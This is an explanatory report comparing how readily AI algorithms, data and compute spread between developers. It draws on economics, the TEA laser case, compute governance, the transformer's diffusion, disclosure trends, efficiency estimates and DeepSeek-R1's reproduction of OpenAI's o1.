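# Which inputs to AI development spread most easily: algorithms, data and compute compared

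## What makes an input to AI easy or hard to spread

Developers build modern AI systems from three inputs. Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns, data is the material it learns from, and compute is the processing power of the chips that do the calculations. All three can spread, a process called diffusion. Researchers publish methods, engineers change employers, companies collect text from the web and buy or rent chips, and occasionally someone steals a file. The speed of diffusion affects how long a company or country can keep a lead in AI, and how much a government can achieve by restricting one input rather than another.

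Computer scientists have long divided machine learning into algorithms, data and compute. Ben Buchanan called them the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. During training, the chips repeatedly apply the algorithm to the data and adjust those numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. The weights are therefore a product of the three inputs rather than a fourth input, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating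 the training.

### Rivalry and excludability

A chip and a research paper differ in two respects for which economists have names. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, took both terms from the study of public finance and used them to explain economic growth. Rivalry, he noted, is a fact about the technology alone, while excludability also depends on the law and on devices such as encryption. Most rivalrous goods are excludable too. (His exception is a parking space at a shopping centre, where keeping people out would cost more than the space is worth.)

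Romer's interest was in goods that many can use at once but that an owner can partly fence off, and his standard example is the design for a new product. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and one factory with 100 workers then turns out 100,000 drives a year. A second factory and another 100 workers double the output, and nobody has to design the drive again. If A stands for designs and X for rivalrous inputs such as factories and workers, output F obeys

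F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

for any multiple λ. Now let the firm spend 20,000 hours on the design and get a 30-megabyte drive for its trouble. Two factories and 200 workers then produce three times the original storage, so that doubling everything, design included, more than doubles the output.

Algorithms and data can be copied, and a newcomer that gets a copy avoids the cost of creating them. It still has to find its own chips, electricity and working hours.

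Many firms could use an idea at once, but its owner may not let them, and selling it is difficult. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he knows it, and by then he has it for free. If the sale goes through anyway, the first buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and resell it, which ends the seller's monopoly. The owner might prefer to keep the information secret and use it only in his own business. Arrow thought this wasteful, since others might make better use of it. He also thought the secret would be hard to keep, because productive use reveals at least part of it and employees who change firms take knowledge with them. Patents and contracts give only partial protection, because it is very hard to define one item of information sharply enough to distinguish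 it from similar ones. A company that sells access to an AI model is in much the same position, because it earns nothing unless people use the model, and every use shows them something about it.

Data, like ideas, is nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images without using them up. They distinguish ideas, which are instructions for making something, from data, which is an ingredient. Data is easier to transfer, because it can be sent electronically, whereas people spend years in education to absorb ideas. But data is also easier to keep from others, because an owner can encrypt and monitor a very large file, while an engineer who changes jobs takes ideas along. In their example of the self-driving car industry, everyone knew the method (machine learning), but each firm guarded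 its own driving records. Firms have a reason to guard their data, since selling it may help a competitor replace them.

Whether data spreads depends a good deal on what its owner wants. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which announced a large open collection of web text, observed that the makers of the language models Llama 3 and Mixtral let anyone download the models' weights but had not released the training text, and that outsiders knew very little about how that text was put together.

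### Why compute is easier to withhold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was written mainly by researchers at OpenAI and at several universities and research institutes. It uses these differences to argue that governments wanting to influence AI should focus on chips, because of four properties that chips have.

Compute is detectable. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, and the building needs so much power and cooling that it will usually be visible in satellite images. Compute is excludable because a person must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it as a last resort. It is also rivalrous, since two users cannot have the same processing power at the same moment. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Few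 companies make it. Figures from 2020 to 2023 collected by Sastry and colleagues show that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and the Dutch company ASML alone built the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Published data and algorithms offer no such handle. Once people have downloaded a paper, deleting it from the website does nothing about their copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. They sum up the comparison in a set of ratings, which also cover talent (the people who do the work) and the trained model:

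| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They are more cautious than the paper's introduction, which groups data, algorithms and trained models as goods that are easy to share and hard for anyone to control. Data and models get "medium" for excludability in the table, which fits Jones and Tonetti's finding that an owner who has never released a file can often keep it private.

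There is some direct evidence that the need for compute slows diffusion. According to Sastry and colleagues, the first groups to reproduce GPT-3 either had plenty of compute or had received large grants from organisations that did. But this is only one model, and groups with plenty of compute usually have plenty of talent too, so we can't separate the effects of the two from this case.

Sastry and colleagues add some serious qualifications to their argument. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs there, and most data centres host much work unrelated to AI. Smaller models can also matter. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took, so no control aimed at giant clusters would have caught it.

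Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and better chips perform more operations per dollar, so any particular capability gradually comes within reach of people with modest hardware. The paper argues that the newest capabilities nevertheless keep getting more expensive as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, so a shortage of compute still keeps most organisations from the most capable models of the day. That helps a government that wants to stay ahead of a competitor, but it does little more than delay the spread of a capability that a government wants nobody ever to have.

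People also get around restrictions. When the United States imposed export controls that forbid selling advanced AI chips to China without a licence, some buyers used smugglers, bought chips just outside the rules, or rented machines abroad. In the long run, the authors expect such controls to strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain without American participation, though they think building one would be extremely hard.

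Renting lets compute spread while the chips stay where they are. A customer on another continent sends instructions over a network and receives the results, and the owner can end the arrangement at any time. Once a chip is sold, the buyer holds it and decides who else can use it.

### What written instructions leave out

A laboratory that has read everything about a device may still be unable to build it because it lacks tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Rivalry and excludability do not explain this obstacle. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how such skill spread in one small field of physics.

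The device was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", had one running early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had made a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from. By the time he wrote, much had been published about the laser. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser,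 or had taken on somebody from one. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved people who moved for a long period.

Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always includes enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for someone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

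But nobody could have supplied much of the missing information, because the builders themselves did not know what mattered. One laser turned out to depend on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant, and a man from Origin spotted this only through long experience. Another laboratory passed on the equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group that received the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. A second British laboratory roughed out the shape with a file, using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

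Collins offered all this as an illustration and did not rule out that someone could succeed from publications, or reinvent the laser without reading any. A French and a British laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with one later design. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports a longer delay. Western scientists needed twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how slowly a vibrating crystal loses its energy), partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

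How far this applies to AI is unclear. A computer program is a far more complete set of instructions than a drawing of an electrode, since a machine carries it out line by line. Some AI developers also publish much more than Origin did. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains which experiments led to each choice in building its collection of web text, and it came out with the code, the processing library and the models trained to test those choices. But training a very large model partly depends on keeping thousands of machines working together, and the TEA laser case raises the question of whether people who can do that can fully explain how in writing.

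Tacit knowledge, where it matters, spreads more like a chip than like a paper. Romer contrasts a design, which can be photocopied for almost nothing, with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person can work in only one place at a time.

### Copying files and moving chips: an example

A rough calculation shows how large these differences are. It assumes a connection that carries 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, a second, and a transfer that uses all of it.

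| What moves | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | 2 megabytes | under 2 thousandths of a second |
| Weights of a model the size of GPT-3 | 350 gigabytes | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| Weights of a model ten times larger | 3.5 terabytes | 47 minutes |
| FineWeb, first release | 44 terabytes | 9.8 hours |

The paper's size is a round number assumed for a document with figures. The size of the weight files assumes that each of the 175 billion numbers in GPT-3 takes up two bytes, a common format; a more compressed format would make the files smaller. Hugging Face lists FineWeb at 44 terabytes and 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens. At the same number of bytes per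 token, that would be about 54 terabytes and take about twelve hours to transfer. Real connections are slower than ideal ones, but even at a tenth of the speed, the first release would transfer in about four days.

A cluster of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need 25,000 eight-chip machines. Sastry and colleagues put the consumption of each machine at 10.2 kilowatts, so together they would draw 255 megawatts. Networking, storage and cooling would bring the total to roughly 300 megawatts, which by the same paper's rule of thumb is as much power as a few hundred thousand American households use. The cluster cannot be sent over a network. Somebody has to obtain the chips, ship them, and put up a building with enough power to run them. In early 2024, even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large chip orders. A large data centre cost up to several billion dollars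 at that time, and only around 140 in the world were above 100 megawatts.

The cluster also determines how useful the downloaded files are. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate that training achieves 30 percent of that. At this rate, 200,000 chips would finish in about four days, while a single machine with eight chips would need about 267 years. Both figures are optimistic, since a huge cluster loses efficiency to communication and a single machine would not have enough memory. Someone with one machine can therefore download the paper almost instantly and the text overnight, but still be hardly any closer to a model of that class.

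Someone who has a trained model's weights doesn't need to repeat the training. Running one copy of the model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, by the same paper's estimate. The file of weights also copies faster than the text did.

Compute also affects the other inputs before anyone copies them. *The FineWeb Datasets* acknowledges that limited computing power kept most of its experiments smaller than its makers would have liked, and that larger ones might have given more reliable guidance on how to filter the text.

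### Four questions for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare a published algorithm with a stolen file or a shipment of chips.

The cost of copying an input is the price of a second copy, excluding what it cost to create the first. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but copying a skill requires training another person, and copying a chip requires manufacturing another one.

How long the TEA laser took to spread depends on whether one counts from its announcement or from when it first ran. Seven British laboratories had built the laser, or were working on it, about eighteen months after it was announced and more than three years after it first ran. Official secrecy accounts for two of those years.

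How easily an input spreads depends on what else the receiver needs in order to use it. A description of a method may be useless without somebody who has done the work before, and a corpus is useless for training a large model without a computing cluster. A receiver who has downloaded an input may therefore still be unable to use it.

How easily an input spreads depends partly on whether anyone can stop the spread or undo it, and those who can do one can't always do the other. The owner of a private dataset can prevent its release for years but can't recall it once strangers have copies. A cloud company, however, can let a customer use its chips and end that access the next day.

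## The transformer paper: how a published algorithm spread, and what laboratories publish now

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Google's competitors got the design and working code for free. They still had to find their own training text and chips, so the transformer's history gives some idea of how much a company gains from a free algorithm alone. The leading laboratories have since become much more reluctant to publish their methods.

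### What the transformer does

Before 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes one token at a time and updates a running summary of everything so far. Information from early in a long text tends to fade from that summary. LSTMs are also slow to train because they must process tokens in order, so they can't make full use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

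Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary and connected each token directly to the others. For every token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols,

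Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Take the sentence "The pump failed because it was old", and suppose the scaled scores of "it" against "pump", "failed" and "because" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by their sum. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "pump". A transformer does several such calculations side by side, passes the results through an ordinary neural network, and repeats the whole procedure over many layers.

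During training, a chip can process all the positions in a text at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

### How rivals took it up

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation. Their larger model beat every published English-to-German system after three and a half days of training on eight Nvidia chips. The paper listed the layer sizes, training settings and public datasets, and Google released the code the same month. A university department could afford the hardware to repeat the experiment. Unlike the laser builders in Collins's study, a reader could get a transformer working without asking anybody for help.

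Researchers who wanted more than a translation system had to do further work themselves. In January 2018, another group at Google generated Wikipedia-style articles using only the half of the network that produces text. OpenAI used the same half for the first GPT, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford and colleagues, 2018). Radford and colleagues trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly adjusted it for tasks such as answering questions. The model appeared in June 2018, a year after Google's transformer paper. It had 117 million parameters (weights) and took a month to train on eight chips. It set new records on nine of twelve benchmarks. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points.

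Google published BERT in October 2018. Baidu published ERNIE, which built on BERT, in April 2019, and Facebook published RoBERTa in July 2019. Microsoft announced a transformer with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, and Huawei announced one with up to 200 billion in April 2021. These are the dates when the companies announced their own models, but all of them could have run Google's transformer code in 2017. Google obtained a United States patent on the design in 2019, but its competitors kept building transformers.

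Transformer models soon needed more hardware than the original experiment had used. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute, according to figures collected in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). By then, the freely available algorithm was a small part of what a new competitor needed.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

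In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a paper that described the model and how it had collected the training text (from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted). It published only the smallest of four versions, saying that people might use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news or spam. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained their own model of that size, which they published in August. They had rebuilt the text collection from OpenAI's description and estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution delayed the spread of such a model by about six months, because the paper contained nearly all the information needed to reproduce it.

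Laboratories also published advice on how to use compute. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. They recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), which found that the model and its data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Anyone planning a large training run could now estimate how well the model would perform and how to divide compute between model size and data.

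OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 contained little a competitor could use. OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Pilz and colleagues compared the report with the GPT-2 paper, which had described the architecture, data and algorithms. They concluded that frontier companies were increasingly keeping new algorithms to themselves. They thought such improvements now spread mainly when employees changed jobs, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery.

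Google, which published the transformer paper, also became more careful about sharing its research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One of its researchers told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Google DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The newspaper relied mainly on current and former employees, and outsiders cannot count the papers a company holds back.

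### What laboratories publish in 2026

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They check whether a company discloses each of 100 items about its leading model, such as the sources of its data, the compute it used or the rules for its users. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies and found an average of about 41 points, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

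Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues added new items, made some old ones harder to satisfy, and assessed a different group of companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated the December 2025 edition as current in October 2026, warned about the change in criteria. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it used 6 × 10²³ operations for training, but in 2025 it gave no figure. Companies were also less willing to take part. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

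A company's total score is a poor guide to how much a rival could learn from it, because many of the items concern user policies or effects on society. The items on the model itself, which cover basic facts such as size and architecture, matter more for diffusion. According to Stanford CRFM, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on these items. The two Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored some points on them, although their totals were only 32 and 26.

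The largest American developers mostly publish test results and descriptions of risks, and keep their methods and their best models' weights private. Leading Chinese developers publish weights much more often. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reported that the strongest open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, were overwhelmingly Chinese. There are American exceptions, including a major laboratory that Mozilla says returned to open weights during the summer. The same contrast appeared in one week late in the year, when Baidu published the weights of a new low-cost model while OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s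 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

A company can publish a model's weights without explaining how it made the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. But the finding about training data is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the models Mozilla favours. Tech.eu describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code, and calls this unusual.

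University researchers still publish a great deal, though their papers often omit compute too. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined roughly 6,000 papers on large AI models, most of them accepted at major conferences between 2022 and 2024. About three-quarters had a senior author at an academic institution. Only 16.5 percent of the papers reported how many graphics processors the work had used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed authors, and where both figures were available, 46 percent reported using more processors than their paper stated. Some of the difference came from experiments left out of the papers.

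### Arguments for publishing and for withholding

The economic argument for publishing follows from Arrow and Romer. If a laboratory keeps a discovery secret, others have to pay to make it again. Publication also lets outsiders check what a company claims. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, a customer cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had the answer in its training data. Wan and colleagues also argue that governments and the public need to know how AI companies work to hold them to account and keep the market competitive.

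Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their methods, since publishing them spares competitors the cost of the research. The public argument for withholding concerns misuse. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with designing biological weapons, to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to reach others later. Governments and companies can use the time in between to prepare defences, and publishing a method permanently shortens that time.

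Judging by GPT-2, withholding a model achieves little if the published description is good enough for others to reproduce it. A developer who withholds the description too might gain more time, though others rediscovered the method that OpenAI later kept secret for its first reasoning model. Disclosing how much electricity a training run used, or how a company tests for risks, gives a competitor very little help. Disclosing a new training method might save the competitor months, and disclosing the amount of compute used would at least give it a target. Pilz and colleagues recommend that large developers share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, which they could do without publishing their methods.

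### Why the largest gains need the most compute

Anyone can read a published algorithm, but it may not help everyone equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the improvements in language models had come from. The figures below are from the paper's 2026 revision. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that training a model to a given level of performance took 1/22,000 as many operations in 2023 as in 2012.

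The researchers first swapped individual components of a small transformer and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same prediction error. They varied the activation function, the way the network encodes word positions, the normalization of its internal numbers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates implied that a modern transformer was 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was a factor of 76, far below 22,000.

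Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, all on the same web text. They fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, C is the compute and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can avoid. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. A transformer with components from around 2017 reached 0.089, so most of the difference came from the switch to transformers and little from later refinements.

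Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the avoidable error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. If a transformer trained with compute C reaches the same error as an LSTM trained with G times as much, then G is proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

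The correction of Kaplan's rule by Hoffmann and colleagues behaves similarly, but for a different reason. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla curve was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. For a run of 10²³ operations, their formulas for Kaplan's rule give a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formulas give 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. A developer using the Chinchilla formulas could match the first model's error with about a seventh of the compute. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and it matters much less in small runs. These figures compare two published rules, and nobody knows how many developers had followed Kaplan's.

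The results imply a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM when extended to the 2023 level of compute. The switch to the 2017-style transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the new balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, the two gains that grow with compute make up 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny run, the same inventions may be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that the paper estimates for ten years of cheaper and faster chips.

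A public algorithm can favour whoever has the most chips. If one developer has a thousand times the compute of another, and the fitted curves hold for both, its avoidable error is 63 percent of the other's when both train LSTMs and 53 percent when both train transformers. Both improve by switching, but the relative lead of the developer with more compute grows. The experiments did not measure what a lower error lets a model do, so they don't show how much this matters to users.

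The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Gundlach and colleagues ran all their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, then extended the trend lines to training runs about ten thousand or more times larger than the biggest they describe. When they changed the gap between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, holding the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to nearly 36,000. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study did not test data, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range tested is much better supported than any of the large totals.

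If the finding holds at larger scales, it also affects who can make the next discovery. An idea that works well only in very large training runs may look mediocre in small ones. The typical paper in Hao and colleagues' sample used four graphics processors, which is enough to invent such an idea but perhaps not to recognise its value. Secrecy would also slow progress less than expected, because a company can get more out of widely known algorithms by using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports moderately strong evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will be ineffective unless somebody also limits compute.

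### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler model, in which everyone benefits from an improvement at the same rate. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware price and speed determine how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). Performance is therefore f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve over time.

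An improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also lets a given sum of money buy more performance (the performance effect).

Suppose better algorithms make training three times more efficient every year. A training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $33 million in a year and $11 million in two years. A company that could never have raised $100 million may well be able to raise $11 million. But a company that still spends $100 million in two years will get a model that would cost $900 million to train today. The smaller company will have reached the larger one's current level, but the larger one will still be ahead because it spends nine times as much. Cheaper chips strengthen both effects. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which would bring the $11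 million down to about $5.6 million.

Their paper gives a real example of roughly this size. Two years after OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price. That works out to costs falling by a factor of 3.2 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. Image recognition got cheaper even faster. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

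In this model, the leader stays ahead as long as better performance is worth having, but sometimes further improvement stops being worth much. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more spending could not produce a meaningful lead. Where performance has such a ceiling, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, and everyone else catches up.

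Pilz and colleagues discuss two reasons why real leaders may do better than the model suggests. Leaders increase their spending, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. They also keep some of their improvements secret, so not everyone gets the same efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues' results add a third reason, which is that even a public improvement may be worth less in a small training run than in a large one.

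### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold yearly gain used above is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on many language models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated a factor of three a year. Scher (2025) looked for models that reached the same benchmark scores with less and less training compute, and estimated a factor of twenty. Anson Ho has collected the available estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay that gives his own views. His current guess is a factor of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between two and fifty, though he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

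The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers can't measure efficiency without knowing how much compute a model used, and companies often no longer publish this. Ho also admits that his statistical model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Even figures that agree may not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some well-known estimates of three or four times a year concern the cost of training a model, while another concerns the cost of running one.

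Much of the measured gain may come from data rather than algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, describes an experiment with published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of design and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together the improvements came to a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han caution that large models may depend less on careful filtering, and that the main benefit of many new designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot detect. But if their result applies even partly to large models, companies that publish a design and keep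 the data private are withholding the more valuable of the two.

How long a smaller developer has to wait depends heavily on which estimate is used. The last two columns of this table are simple arithmetic, based on the assumptions that the gain is the same for everyone and that chips do not get cheaper.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated range | Cost in two years of a $100 million run | Years until it costs $1 million |
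|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh (small models, public data and designs) | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | $41 million | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | none given per year | $23 million | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | $11 million | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's current guess) | 10 | 2 to 50 | $1 million | 2.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | $250,000 | 1.5 |

The narrow range in the first row reflects only the statistical noise in one small experiment. The higher estimates are based on models that companies released, including some trained on the outputs of larger models. The compute figures usually exclude the compute used to train those larger models. A developer without access to such a model, or to the private data behind the best results, should expect to wait longer than the lower rows suggest.

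## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: how a secret method was found again

A laboratory that keeps a method secret can still lose exclusive use of it if others work it out for themselves. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. About four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and published its weights and a description of its training.

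### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

A reasoning model works through a problem step by step in a long written chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of 12 September, reported that OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts instead of giving it examples to imitate. It also reported that accuracy rose smoothly both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question.

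OpenAI also published scores that competitors could aim for. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a fifteen-question exam for strong secondary-school students, and every answer is a whole number. With one attempt per question on the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o got 9 percent right, the o1 preview released that day got 45 percent, and the full o1 got 74 percent.

The announcement left out the training algorithm, the training questions, the rule for rewarding an attempt and the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the chains of thought and showed users only a summary. It wanted to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation without exposing users to it, but it also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't read.

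### The models that followed

DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, and let users watch the model's reasoning. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the preview performed as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests. *Reasoning Revealed* reports the company's figures, which show the preview scoring 52.5 percent on AIME against 44.6 percent for o1-preview, and outscoring it on three of six reasoning tests. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview at the end of November, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December. DeepSeek released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. Moonshot, another Chinese company, presented its Kimi k1.5 the same day.

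In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the finished model with the December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (percent correct) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
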